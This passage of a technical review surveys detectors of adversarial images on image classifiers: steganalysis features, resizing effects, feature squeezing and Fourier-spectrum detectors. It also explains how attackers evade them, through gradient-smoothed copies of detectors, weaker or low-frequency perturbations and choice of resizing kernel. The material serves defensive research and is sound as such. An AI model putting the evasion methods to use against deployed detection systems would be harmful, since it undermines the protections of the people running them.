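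One of their targets was the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), which Jinyu Tian and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (2021). SID is based on the idea that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes, where a slight shift of the boundary changes the label. It therefore also runs each image through a second classifier, which first uses a wavelet transform to split the image into bands of coarse and fine detail and gives the bands different weights. SID flags images on which the two classifiers' outputs differ too much. The lowest AUC that Tian and colleagues reported for any single attack was 0.95.

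An attack on SID counted as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label that had been chosen at random and the detector did not flag the image. At a false positive rate of 5%, Orthogonal PGD succeeded on 93.1% of the images with an $\epsilon$ of about 2.5 grey levels and on all of them with 8 grey levels. It still succeeded on 98.4% with 8 grey levels when the threshold was so strict that the detector flagged half of all unmodified images.

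### Whether hand-made features resist such attacks

These attacks need gradients, but SPAM's features are counts, which change only in whole-number steps and so have no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues argued that attacks on the detector "cannot be directly performed" because it is not a neural network, and they called designing such an attack an open problem.

Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt SPAM to get around this. For each value a difference can take, they added up all the differences that round to it and divided the sum by that value. Three differences of 2 add up to 6, which divided by 2 gives 3, the same as the count. If one difference grows to 2.1, the result becomes 3.05, so the feature responds smoothly to small changes and has a useful gradient. They also replaced the FLD ensemble with a small three-layer neural network.

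With gradients from this copy, Orthogonal PGD succeeded on 98.8% of ImageNet pictures at an $\epsilon$ of about 2.5 grey levels and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector's AUC fell to about 0.5. The best attack Liu and colleagues had reported succeeded less than 3% of the time.

This shows that SPAM's counting step does not protect it, but it leaves part of the claim untested. The attacked detector used a neural network to classify images, so the attack did not test the FLD ensemble. Bryniarski and colleagues also left out SRM because they considered it only marginally better than SPAM. That reason is doubtful, because in Liu and colleagues' C&W test SRM detected 90.9% of the adversarial images and SPAM detected 67.8%.

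Bonnet and colleagues' experiment also bears on this claim. SCRMQ1 belongs to the SRM family and was used with a linear classifier, not a neural network. GINA cut its detection rate from 81.2% to 3.8% without using any gradients from it, while SRNet, the neural detector, held up better. SCRMQ1 had not been trained on GINA images and might do better if it were, but its lack of gradients did not protect it. A defender could also keep the detector's features secret, but GINA did not rely on knowledge of them.

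### Newer detectors and newer tests

The classifiers in these experiments date from 2014 to 2019, so the detection rates may not carry over to current classifiers. The hand-made features still work well on some hidden content. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) used SRM on several methods that hide a whole picture inside another, and detected all but one with more than 99% accuracy. However, a whole picture is a far larger message than most perturbations, and those methods had not been adapted to evade SRM.

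Recent detectors of adversarial images often use evidence other than pixel statistics. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same way, to measure how closely a picture matches a small set of special captions. The method needs no access to the classifier or knowledge of the attack. To address the problem of detectors becoming outdated, *GraphRectify* (2026) adapts a detector built for one classifier to another. Its evaluation includes attacks that take the detector into account.

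*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) detects adversarial images from inconsistencies between a network's layers, and tests its detector against both Orthogonal PGD and a weighted-sum attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, the weighted-sum attack alone reduced the detector's robust accuracy, a measure of how often the defence holds under attack, to between 20.7% and 23.4% across the three values of $\lambda$ tested.

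## How the resizing method used before an attack changes detection

Steganalysis detectors rely on the relations between neighbouring pixels, and resizing changes those relations before any attack begins. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a typical ImageNet photograph of about 500 by 375 has to be shrunk first. In *Effect of Image Down-sampling on Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Peng, Li and colleagues found that the choice of interpolation kernel changed the accuracy of the steganalysis detector ESRM by up to 8.3 percentage points.

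### The same attacks on three versions of a photograph

Peng and colleagues shrank each photograph with a nearest-neighbour, bilinear or Lanczos kernel until its shorter side matched the classifier's input size, then cropped the centre. They attacked the cropped image, so the perturbation was never resized.

They ran BIM for ten steps of one grey level, with an $\epsilon$ of 1, 3 or 5. For C&W they varied the confidence $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must outscore the correct one. With $\kappa=0$ the attack can stop as soon as the label changes. Higher values push the image further into the wrong class and usually need a larger perturbation.

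In a pilot with 1,000 photographs, the results for nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing differed by about 10 points at $\epsilon=1$. The main experiment used 5,000 photographs, five from each ImageNet class, split evenly between training and testing ESRM. The table gives ESRM's accuracy on equal numbers of untouched and adversarial pictures, where guessing would score 50%.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Nearest-neighbour | Lanczos | Bilinear |
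|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, $\epsilon=1$ | 83.78% | 86.48% | 92.08% |
| BIM, $\epsilon=3$ | 92.48% | – | – |
| BIM, $\epsilon=5$ | 94.82% | 97.83% | 98.97% |
| C&W, $\kappa=0$ | 54.31% | – | 59.37% |
| C&W, $\kappa=10$ | 67.51% | 70.49% | – |
| C&W, $\kappa=20$ | 74.86% | 77.87% | 82.33% |

The dashes replace four values that duplicate other cells in the published table. These values are probably misprints, because they contradict the paper's statement that accuracy was always highest after bilinear resizing and lowest after nearest-neighbour resizing.

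With 5,000 test pictures, chance would typically shift an accuracy near 90% by about half a point, so the 8.3-point gap between nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing at $\epsilon=1$ is too large to be explained by chance. At $\epsilon=5$ the gap is only 4.15 points, but ESRM's error rate is about five times as high after nearest-neighbour resizing (5.2%) as after bilinear (1.0%).

The kernels ranked in the same order with a second classifier, Inception-V3, but the gaps between them were smaller. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its larger input of 299 by 299 pixels. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has a scaling ratio of 1.67 for ResNet-50 and 1.25 for Inception-V3. As the ratio approaches 1, all three kernels return nearly the original picture, so the gaps shrink toward zero.

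ESRM's accuracy on C&W was 54.31% here after nearest-neighbour resizing at $\kappa=0$, whereas the rates that Liu and colleagues reported in its original tests correspond to about 93%. The kernel cannot explain a difference of almost 40 points. Liu and colleagues attacked a different classifier, VGG-16, and trained on ten times as many photographs, which matters for a detector with 34,671 features. Bonnet and colleagues also failed to reproduce the original steganalysis results. The differences between kernels are therefore probably more reliable than the accuracy figures.

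### Why noise stands out more after averaging

Unlike nearest-neighbour resizing, the other two kernels mix several old pixels into each new one. Peng and colleagues argue that this makes neighbouring pixels in the small image depend more strongly on each other, so a perturbation disturbs them more.

Suppose that each pixel value in a row has a variance of 1 and that two pixels at distance $d$ have a correlation of $0.9^d$, so direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.9. If two pixels each have variance $v$ and their covariance is $c$, their difference has variance $2(v-c)$. In the full-length row, the difference between direct neighbours therefore has variance $2(1-0.9)=0.20$.

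There are two simple ways to halve the row:

- **Keep every second pixel.** The new neighbours used to be two pixels apart, so their correlation is 0.81 and their difference has variance $2(1-0.81)=0.38$.
- **Average each pair.** Each average has variance $(1+0.9)/2=0.95$. The covariance of adjacent averages is $(0.9+2\times0.81+0.729)/4\approx0.812$, so their difference has variance $2(0.95-0.812)\approx0.28$.

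Now an attacker adds independent noise of variance 0.01 to every pixel of the halved row. Each difference involves two pixels, so its variance rises by 0.02, or about 5% if the program kept every second pixel and 7% if it averaged pairs. The percentage is higher with averaging because averaging leaves less natural variation to mask the noise.

This also explains why ESRM did better after bilinear resizing than after Lanczos resizing, even though the Lanczos kernel uses more old pixels. When a new pixel falls midway between two old ones, the bilinear kernel averages the two. The Lanczos kernel in Peng and colleagues' paper, which reaches two pixels to each side, also gives small negative weights to the next pixel on either side. These negative weights sharpen the picture and undo part of the smoothing.

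| How the row is halved | Weights on old pixels | Variance of neighbour differences | Increase from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | $1$ | 0.38 | 5% |
| Lanczos | $-\tfrac1{16},\ \tfrac9{16},\ \tfrac9{16},\ -\tfrac1{16}$ | 0.33 | 6% |
| Bilinear | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12$ | 0.28 | 7% |
| Bilinear, widened for the ratio of 2 | $\tfrac18,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac18$ | 0.19 | 10% |

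The first three rows are in the same order as ESRM's accuracy. The experiment did not include the bicubic kernel, which has the same weights as Lanczos at this position and so should also fall between nearest-neighbour and bilinear.

The example exaggerates the noise. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, a noise variance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical change of 5 grey levels. With changes of 1 grey level, all the percentages would be 25 times smaller, though their ratios would stay the same. The example also uses one variance where ESRM uses thousands of counts, and it assumes independent noise, which a BIM perturbation is not. It therefore gives a reason for the order of the kernels but cannot predict the size of the gaps between them.

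### The same effect with hidden messages

Steganalysts already knew that shrinking a picture changes how well it hides a message. Kodovsky and Fridrich (2013) found in *Steganalysis in resized images* that the usual rule, the square-root law, fails when the smaller picture is a shrunken copy of the larger one, because shrinking also changes the statistics of the pixels. Under that law, the amount of data someone can hide at a given risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a picture with a quarter of the pixels should hold half as much.

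In the example above, the noise raises the variance of neighbour differences in the full-length row from 0.20 to 0.22, an increase of 10%. With every second pixel removed, the same noise raises it by only 5%. The shorter row has fewer pixels, and each provides less evidence of the noise.

Kodovsky and Fridrich modelled rows of pixels as Markov chains, in which each pixel depends only on the one before it. They used this model to calculate the Fisher information for the simplest kernel, the box kernel. Fisher information measures how much the pixels reveal about a small rate of changes. They then derived how the safe message length should change with the size of the picture. Their longer paper, *Effect of image downsampling on steganographic security* (2014), reports that the theory fitted experiments with LSB matching rather well over a limited range of scaling ratios.

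The longer paper also examined four settings of a resize: the kernel, the scaling ratio, antialiasing (which usually means widening the kernel) and the alignment of the new pixel grid with the old one. Alignment can matter as much as the kernel. If the new pixels in the halved row fall exactly on old ones, the normal-width bilinear and Lanczos kernels both just keep every second pixel, so they give the same result. The same perturbation can therefore be easier to detect after "bilinear" resizing in one program than in another.

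### Feature squeezing

ESRM works directly on relations between pixels, so some sensitivity to resizing is unsurprising. For comparison, Peng and colleagues tested a detector that uses the classifier's output. This method, proposed in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), simplifies an image slightly and checks whether the output changes. The output should stay much the same for an ordinary photograph, but it may change for an adversarial image because the simplification can remove a faint perturbation.

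Their best detector for ImageNet runs the classifier on the picture and on three "squeezed" copies:

- One copy has 5 bits per colour channel instead of 8. This leaves 32 possible values about 8 grey levels apart, so a change of 2 or 3 grey levels often disappears in the rounding.
- The second has gone through a median filter with a window of 2 by 2 pixels.
- For the third, a program takes the small patch around each pixel, searches a larger area for patches that look similar, and averages them. This method, non-local means, reduces noise with less blurring of edges.

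Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's list of class probabilities for picture $x$, and let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the squeezed copies. The detector's score is

$$\max_{k}\ \lVert g(x)-g(x_k)\rVert_1$$

that is, the differences between the two lists, added up without their signs, for the copy that disagrees most. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 before squeezing, and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the untouched training pictures exceeded it, which came to about 1.21 on ImageNet. They needed no adversarial pictures to set it, whereas ESRM learns from examples of an attack.

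On ImageNet with the MobileNet classifier, the detector flagged 85.9% of successful adversarial images and 8.3% of untouched test images. It flagged at least 91% of the images from the Euclidean version of C&W, but only 64.4% of BIM images and 43.4% of FGSM images. Xu and colleagues suspected that BIM and FGSM make changes too large for squeezing to remove. ESRM is weaker against small changes, since larger ones leave stronger traces in the pixels.

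An attacker can get past the combined detector by making the perturbation stronger. Sharma and Chen (2018) did this with little visible distortion on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*.

An attacker can also include the detector's score in the attack's loss, as He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They concluded that the combined detector does not stop an adaptive attacker. Xu and colleagues repeated this attack on MNIST against a stricter version of their detector. It succeeded on 68% of the digits, but many of the resulting images were badly distorted. When they limited each change to 0.3 of the brightness range, the success rate fell to 1%. They did not run the adaptive attack on ImageNet.

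### A smaller and less consistent effect on feature squeezing

Peng and colleagues tested feature squeezing on 11,000 photographs. They used half to set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5% and measured accuracy on the other half and its adversarial versions.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Nearest-neighbour | Lanczos | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, $\epsilon=1$ | 78.16% | 78.58% | 77.43% |
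| BIM, $\epsilon=3$ | 58.55% | 57.45% | 56.85% |
| BIM, $\epsilon=5$ | 52.80% | 51.61% | 51.32% |
| C&W, $\kappa=0$ | 61.55% | 73.47% | 72.09% |
| C&W, $\kappa=10$ | 82.38% | 84.38% | 83.69% |
| C&W, $\kappa=20$ | 77.99% | 79.77% | 79.99% |

In five of the six rows, the kernels' results differ by at most 2 points. In the sixth, C&W at $\kappa=0$, the gap is 11.9 points, which is larger than any gap for ESRM in the main experiment. Assuming 5% of the untouched test images also exceeded the threshold, the detector found about 28% of these C&W images after nearest-neighbour resizing and 52% after Lanczos. The largest gap for Inception-V3 was 3.3 points.

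The best kernel for the attacker also depends on the detector. Bilinear resizing made BIM easiest for ESRM to detect, but it gave feature squeezing its lowest accuracy in all six BIM tests across the two classifiers, always by less than one percentage point. Attack strength mattered far more than the kernel. At $\epsilon=5$, feature squeezing was little better than guessing on ResNet-50 with any kernel, while ESRM's accuracy was between 94.82% and 98.97%.

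Peng and colleagues suggest that strong attacks and robust classifiers even out the differences between kernels. They note that Inception-V3 classified clean images about equally well after all three resizes, with accuracies between 84.5% and 85.1%. This is weak evidence, because accuracy on clean images doesn't show how much squeezing the images changes the classifier's probabilities.

The threshold might explain the exception at $\kappa=0$, though the experiment did not test this. Adversarial images made at this setting have barely crossed the boundary between classes, so the classifier labels them with low confidence and many of their scores may lie close to the threshold. Nearest-neighbour resizing leaves jagged edges, which squeezing alters even in untouched pictures. If that raised the threshold slightly, the detector would miss many of these images but few of those misclassified with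 higher confidence.

### Benchmarks that resize differently

Peng and colleagues list the resizing kernels in five attack toolkits: bilinear in Cleverhans, RealSafe and Advertorch; bicubic in Foolbox; and nearest-neighbour in EvadeML. Two teams could therefore run BIM at $\epsilon=1$ against ResNet-50, train the same detector, and get about 84% with one toolkit and 92% with another.

Differences of this size can hide real progress or create the appearance of it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, ESRM's detection rate on C&W was only 2.5 percentage points higher than plain SRM's. A fair comparison tests detectors on the same shrunken images. Other researchers can't repeat the test from the kernel's name alone. They also need to know the scaling ratio, the alignment and whether the program widens the kernel.

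### What an attacker gains by choosing the kernel

Peng and colleagues expect attackers to prefer nearest-neighbour resizing. Using it against ESRM requires neither access to the detector nor a larger perturbation. For BIM at $\epsilon=1$, it roughly doubles the detector's error rate, from 7.9% with bilinear resizing to 16.2%.

That gain is small compared with those from attacks designed to avoid detection, such as GINA or Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on SPAM, each of which left a detector no better than guessing. Choosing the kernel is more useful alongside such attacks than in place of them.

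Attackers can choose the resizing method only if the system accepts pictures that are already the right size. A service that shrinks full-size pictures after upload applies its own method. Even where attackers can choose, nearest-neighbour resizing might look suspicious if ordinary users rarely upload pictures shrunk that way.

An unfamiliar kernel could help the attacker more than these figures show, because Peng and colleagues appear to have trained ESRM separately for each kernel and tested it on the same one. A detector trained only on bilinear images might miss more attacks on nearest-neighbour images, or raise more false alarms. Training on a mixture of kernels would be an obvious response, but they did not report testing either mismatched kernels or mixed training.

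They advise defenders to use a more accurate and robust classifier, because feature squeezing did better with Inception-V3 than with ResNet-50 in every comparison. But Inception-V3 also takes larger images, which need less shrinking, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of image size from that of the classifier's accuracy and robustness.

Replications of these results are hard to find. Peng and colleagues left other kinds of processing before the attack, such as smoothing or adding noise, to future work, and no follow-up seems to have been published. The row of pixels suggests that smoothing the photograph first would make the attack easier to detect. Averaging with weights ¼, ½, ¼ reduces the variance of the differences between neighbouring pixels in the full-length row from 0.20 to 0.07. The same attack noise then raises that variance by 29% instead of 10%. Adding harmless noise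 first would hide the attack better, but a detector trained on clean photographs might flag that noise too.

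## Detection from the Fourier spectrum, and perturbations filtered to avoid it

Smoothing the perturbation instead of the photograph should make an attack harder to detect, because a high-pass filter removes most of a smooth perturbation. A Fourier spectrum includes low frequencies as well as high ones, so a detector that uses the whole spectrum might still find such a perturbation. Whether it does depends on how much the perturbation changes the spectrum, and at which frequencies.

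### Detecting an attack from the strength of its waves

*SpectralDefense*, by Harder and colleagues, includes a detector that needs only the picture and no access to the classifier. It takes three steps:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of each colour channel separately.
2. Keep the magnitude of every coefficient and discard the phase. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, which gives 3,072 magnitudes.
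3. Pass the magnitudes to a logistic regression. This multiplies each magnitude $M_i$ by a weight $w_i$ learned from examples, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the picture is adversarial:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i M_i)}}$$

The constant $b$ is also learned. Only about half of the magnitudes are distinct, because for real pixel values the coefficients at $(l,k)$ and $(N-l,N-k)$ have the same magnitude.

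Harder and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 test images that a VGG-16 network had classified correctly. They kept the successful attacks, which left about 8,000 pairs of original and adversarial images, and used 80% for training. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, $\epsilon$ was 0.03 of the brightness range, or about 8 grey levels. With a separate detector for each attack, the AUC was 0.997 for FGSM, 0.978 for BIM and 0.979 for PGD. The AUC was 0.609 for DeepFool and 0.561 for C&W, which is little better than guessing.

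A detector trained on any one of the three $\epsilon$-bounded attacks had an AUC of at least 0.973 on the other two, so the defender does not need to know which of them to expect.

The same regression trained on phases instead of magnitudes failed on all five attacks, with scores between 50.5% and 52.8%. Phases can still contain evidence of an attack. Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, gave phases to a convolutional network and detected FGSM on ImageNet pictures with 93.4% accuracy. A convolutional network can compare neighbouring phases, which a logistic regression weighs separately.

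### Why the smallest perturbations escape

The Fourier transform is linear, so each coefficient of an adversarial picture is the photograph's coefficient $F$ plus the perturbation's coefficient $P$ at the same frequency. If the crests of the two waves coincide, the magnitude rises by $|P|$. If the crests of one meet the troughs of the other, it falls by $|P|$. When the crests are unrelated, these changes mostly cancel out over many pictures. For a $P$ much smaller than $F$, what remains is

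$$\text{average of } |F+P| \;\approx\; |F| + \frac{|P|^2}{4|F|}$$

Suppose a wave has a strength of 10 in the photograph. A perturbation of strength 4 raises the average magnitude by 0.4, but one of strength 0.4 raises it by only 0.004. A perturbation ten times smaller thus changes the average a hundred times less, while the natural variation between photographs stays the same. Because the formula has $|F|$ in the denominator, a perturbation is easiest to detect at frequencies where photographs are weak, usually the high ones.

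DeepFool and C&W do make much smaller changes. Shah and colleagues added up the absolute changes to all pixels and divided the sum by the picture's total brightness. On CIFAR-10 this ratio was 13 times smaller for DeepFool than for FGSM, and 18 times smaller for C&W. By the formula, a factor of 13 cuts the average change in a magnitude by a factor of about 170. (Only the relative sizes are safe to use here. An FGSM step of 0.03 should change a picture of medium brightness by about 6%, but the published ratio is 0.12%.)

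Detection is harder on larger pictures, because an attacker can spread the changes over more pixels. On ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, DeepFool's changes were 26 times smaller than FGSM's, and C&W's were 148 times smaller. A convolutional network trained on the Fourier magnitudes had an accuracy of about 91% on FGSM and PGD and 50% on DeepFool and C&W. Adding the phases and a map of local randomness raised accuracy to 98.8% on FGSM and 96.7% on PGD, but it stayed below 52% on DeepFool and C&W. The test used only 1,000 original pictures, but accuracy this close to guessing leaves little doubt that the network fails to detect those two attacks.

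Shah and colleagues then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, to turn adversarial pictures back into clean ones. With all three kinds of features, the classifier then correctly labelled 72.1% of the DeepFool pictures and 69.2% of the C&W pictures.

### Looking inside the classifier

A perturbation too faint to detect in the image must still change the label, so its effect must grow as it passes through the network. Each layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, small images that show where certain patterns occur. The second detector in *SpectralDefense* applies the Fourier transform to these maps.

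Detection improves with depth in the network. Harder and colleagues detected DeepFool with an AUC of 0.621 using the image and the first layer, and 0.948 using the last six layers. Their final version combines six layers from different depths so that the same layers work for all attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUC, picture magnitudes | AUC, feature-map magnitudes | AUC, feature-map phases |
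|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| DeepFool | 0.609 | 0.803 | 0.922 |
| C&W | 0.561 | 0.777 | 0.933 |

This gain may come more from access to the network's internal activity than from Fourier analysis. The feature counts that Harder and colleagues list imply that the maps in the last six layers measure at most 2 by 2 pixels. Maps that small have hardly any spatial frequencies to measure, and the transform only rewrites at most four numbers as sums and differences.

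Results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, followed the same pattern. The Mahalanobis detector uses no Fourier transform and measures how far the network's internal activations for a picture lie from those typical of each class. Its AUC was 0.953 for DeepFool and 0.947 for C&W, against 0.910 and 0.930 for the better Fourier version.

The phase detector also worked across the two difficult attacks. It had an AUC of 0.901 when trained on DeepFool and tested on C&W, and 0.909 when trained on C&W and tested on DeepFool. The magnitude detector trained on C&W had an AUC of 0.331 on DeepFool, which means it usually ranked an untouched image as more suspicious than an attacked one.

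### AutoAttack, larger pictures and smaller steps

In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of detector on AutoAttack, a standard benchmark made up of four attacks. Two are refined versions of PGD. The other two are FAB, which looks for a minimal perturbation, and Square, which tries random changes without using gradients. The attacks targeted two wide residual networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet.

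At an $\epsilon$ of 8 grey levels, the picture-only detector caught 100% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet. The abstract calls these figures "detection accuracy", but they leave out false alarms. Those have to be worked out from the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. If a test contains equal numbers of adversarial and untouched pictures, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

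$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1+t+f}$$

On ImageNet the F1 score was 0.871 and $t$ was 0.993, so $f$ is about 0.29, which means the detector would have flagged more than a quarter of untouched images. The table gives the share of adversarial images caught, followed by the false positive rate calculated this way.

| $\epsilon$ in grey levels | CIFAR-10, picture only | ImageNet, picture only | ImageNet, feature maps |
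|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% / 4% | 99.3% / 29% | 98.7% / 5% |
| 4 | 99.7% / 13% | 91.3% / 45% | 97.3% / 10% |
| 2 | 94.7% / 28% | 72.0% / 67% | 83.3% / 19% |
| 1 | 77.3% / 41% | 56.3% / 55% | 69.3% / 35% |

With a step of 1 grey level on ImageNet, the picture-only detector flagged adversarial and untouched pictures at almost the same rate, and the attack still succeeded on 99.9% of the pictures. An attacker on large pictures can therefore evade this detector by lowering $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack's success rate fell to 49.6% at 1 grey level.

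FAB escaped detection even at 8 grey levels. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the four attacks separately, the picture-only detector's F1 score for FAB was 0.60 on both datasets, below the 0.67 that flagging every picture in a balanced test would score. The detector that used feature maps scored lower still, at 0.55 and 0.52. On CIFAR-10, Square was also harder to detect than the PGD variants, with an F1 score of 0.64 against 0.94 and 0.91.

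The combined benchmark hides this weakness. It runs the attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images where all earlier attacks failed. PGD runs first and succeeds on almost every image, so it probably produced nearly all the images in the main test.

Detection transfers well among attacks that use a fixed budget $\epsilon$, but poorly to attacks that minimise the perturbation. Transfer to other datasets and classifiers is less clear, since Lorenz and colleagues trained a new detector for each dataset and listed transfer to new datasets, networks and attacks as an open question.

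### Removing the fast waves from a perturbation

An attacker who needs a larger perturbation can choose its frequencies instead. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) did this with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also used in JPEG. The DCT is related to the Fourier transform and writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves with real coefficients. In a picture of $d$ by $d$ pixels, the wave with index $j$ along a row advances by an angle $\omega = \pi j/d$ per pixel.

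Their method makes one change to the ordinary attack. After computing the gradient, it takes the gradient's DCT, keeps the lowest $rd$ by $rd$ coefficients, sets the rest to zero, and applies the inverse DCT to get a smooth step. With $r=\tfrac18$, the perturbation can use only 1 in 64 coefficients and contains no wave shorter than 16 pixels along a row or column.

They applied this restriction to the C&W attack on ImageNet images. The last column converts their mean squared error into a typical change per pixel value, assuming brightness runs from 0 to 1.

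| Share of the frequency range kept, $r$ | Free coefficients | Success rate | Typical change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

At $r=\tfrac18$ the attack's success rate did not fall, but it needed changes about 1.6 times as large. Guo and colleagues describe all of these perturbations as imperceptible.

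The effect on a high-pass residual is much larger than the effect on the picture. The second difference of a row, $x(i-1)-2x(i)+x(i+1)$, is twice the residual from the earlier five-pixel example, apart from its sign. It multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by

$$4\sin^2(\omega/2)$$

in size. At $\omega=\pi$, the fastest alternation, this factor is 4. At $\omega=\pi/8$, it is about 0.15. A wave of 4 grey levels therefore leaves a residual of 16 if it alternates from pixel to pixel, but only 0.6 if it repeats every 16 pixels. The slow wave appears about 26 times weaker.

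A real perturbation mixes many waves. If one perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies along a row, and a smoother one of the same size spreads it evenly over frequencies below $\pi/8$, the smoother one's typical residual is about 36 times smaller. It is still about 23 times smaller after adjusting for the smoother perturbation's 1.6 times larger changes.

A low-pass filtered perturbation adds almost nothing to the Fourier spectrum above its cut-off, so a detector that uses only those high frequencies has almost no signal to detect. The perturbation still changes the low frequencies, but photographs are strongest there, and the average change in magnitude, $|P|^2/(4|F|)$, shrinks as $|F|$ grows, where $F$ and $P$ are the Fourier coefficients of the photograph and the perturbation.

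Rounding to whole grey levels when the picture is saved undoes some of the filtering. A gentle slope of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the sudden step contains high frequencies. An attacker therefore can't remove all the high frequencies by filtering before the file is saved.

### When low-frequency attacks work, and when people see them

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted an iterative attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT frequencies. They tested each version on 1,000 pictures against the leading defences from a 2017 competition, each of which cleaned or distorted the picture before an adversarially trained network (one trained on correctly labelled adversarial images) classified it. The low-frequency version always beat the other three, so the attack's success depends on which frequencies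 it uses, not just on having fewer coefficients to search.

The restricted attack also beat the unrestricted one by a wide margin when the perturbation had to get through one of the defences. The winning defence, a trained noise remover, gave no more protection than the network behind it gave alone. The restriction weakened the attack against NasNet, a network with ordinary training.

Sharma and colleagues got similar results when they smoothed the perturbation with an ordinary blur, or shrank it and enlarged it again with a bilinear kernel. An attacker therefore doesn't need a DCT, although enlarging a perturbation may leave a periodic trace. The low-frequency advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to 32×32-pixel images having too narrow a range of frequencies.

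Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations were visible at an $\epsilon$ of 16 grey levels, although unrestricted ones of the same $\epsilon$ were not. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, possibly because the two attacks differ in strength. Guo and colleagues used C&W, which searches for the smallest change that works and needed about 2 grey levels at $r=\tfrac18$, while Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16. People also tend to notice broad blotches more easily than fine grain of the same strength. An attacker who filters a perturbation to evade a detector may therefore have to weaken it so that people don't notice it.

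### Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

Many defences assume that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. Harder and colleagues disputed this after training detectors on parts of the spectrum. For the BIM attack, a detector using only coefficients 8 to 16 reached an AUC of 0.980, and one using only 16 to 24 reached 0.985. The AUC was only 0.538 for coefficients 0 to 8 and 0.590 for 24 to 32. Harder and colleagues took these two outer bands to be the lowest and highest frequencies and concluded that attacks are "rather a mid-frequency issue".

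The numbering makes this conclusion doubtful. In the transform as they define it, frequency rises up to coefficient 16 and then falls, so coefficient 31 has the same frequency as coefficient 1. If the bands are ranges of these coefficients, as the numbers from 0 to 32 suggest, the two middle bands contain the highest frequencies and the two outer bands the lowest. This would explain why the results are nearly the same within each pair, and it fits their plots, where the changes stand out most at high frequencies.

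But CIFAR-10 may be a special case. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured which frequencies affect a classifier's loss most. They proved that the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels gives the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, provided the transform is scaled to preserve lengths. The share of the gradient's power at each frequency measures the model's sensitivity to that frequency.

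For example, a picture of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, has one slow component, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and one fast component, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If the loss gradient is $(3,1)$, its slow part is $4/\sqrt2$ and its fast part is $2/\sqrt2$. The squares are 8 and 2, so 80% of the power is in the slow component. For a gradient of $(3,-1)$, 80% is in the fast component.

Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged such spectra over 1,000 pictures for each model:

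- Models with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies.
- On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, they were most sensitive to low frequencies.
- On ImageNet they responded to a wide range, usually with a peak in the middle, though Inception-V3 leaned towards low frequencies.
- Adversarially trained models were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets.

The spectra of PGD perturbations closely followed the sensitivity of the model under attack. Some agreement is unavoidable, since PGD builds the perturbation from the same gradient that determines this sensitivity. Krishnamachari and colleagues provided better evidence by training a network with a penalty on sensitivity outside the middle frequencies. The perturbations against that network moved to the middle frequencies too.

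Adversarial perturbations are high-frequency for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, on which much of the research on Fourier detectors relies, but not for every classifier. So a detector trained on attacks against one network may give the most weight to the wrong frequencies when someone attacks another.

These measurements also help explain Sharma and colleagues' results. Adversarial training seems to leave networks vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, while ordinary ImageNet networks depend more on higher frequencies. Guo and colleagues' attack shows that low-frequency perturbations can still fool a classifier without adversarial training if they are somewhat larger.

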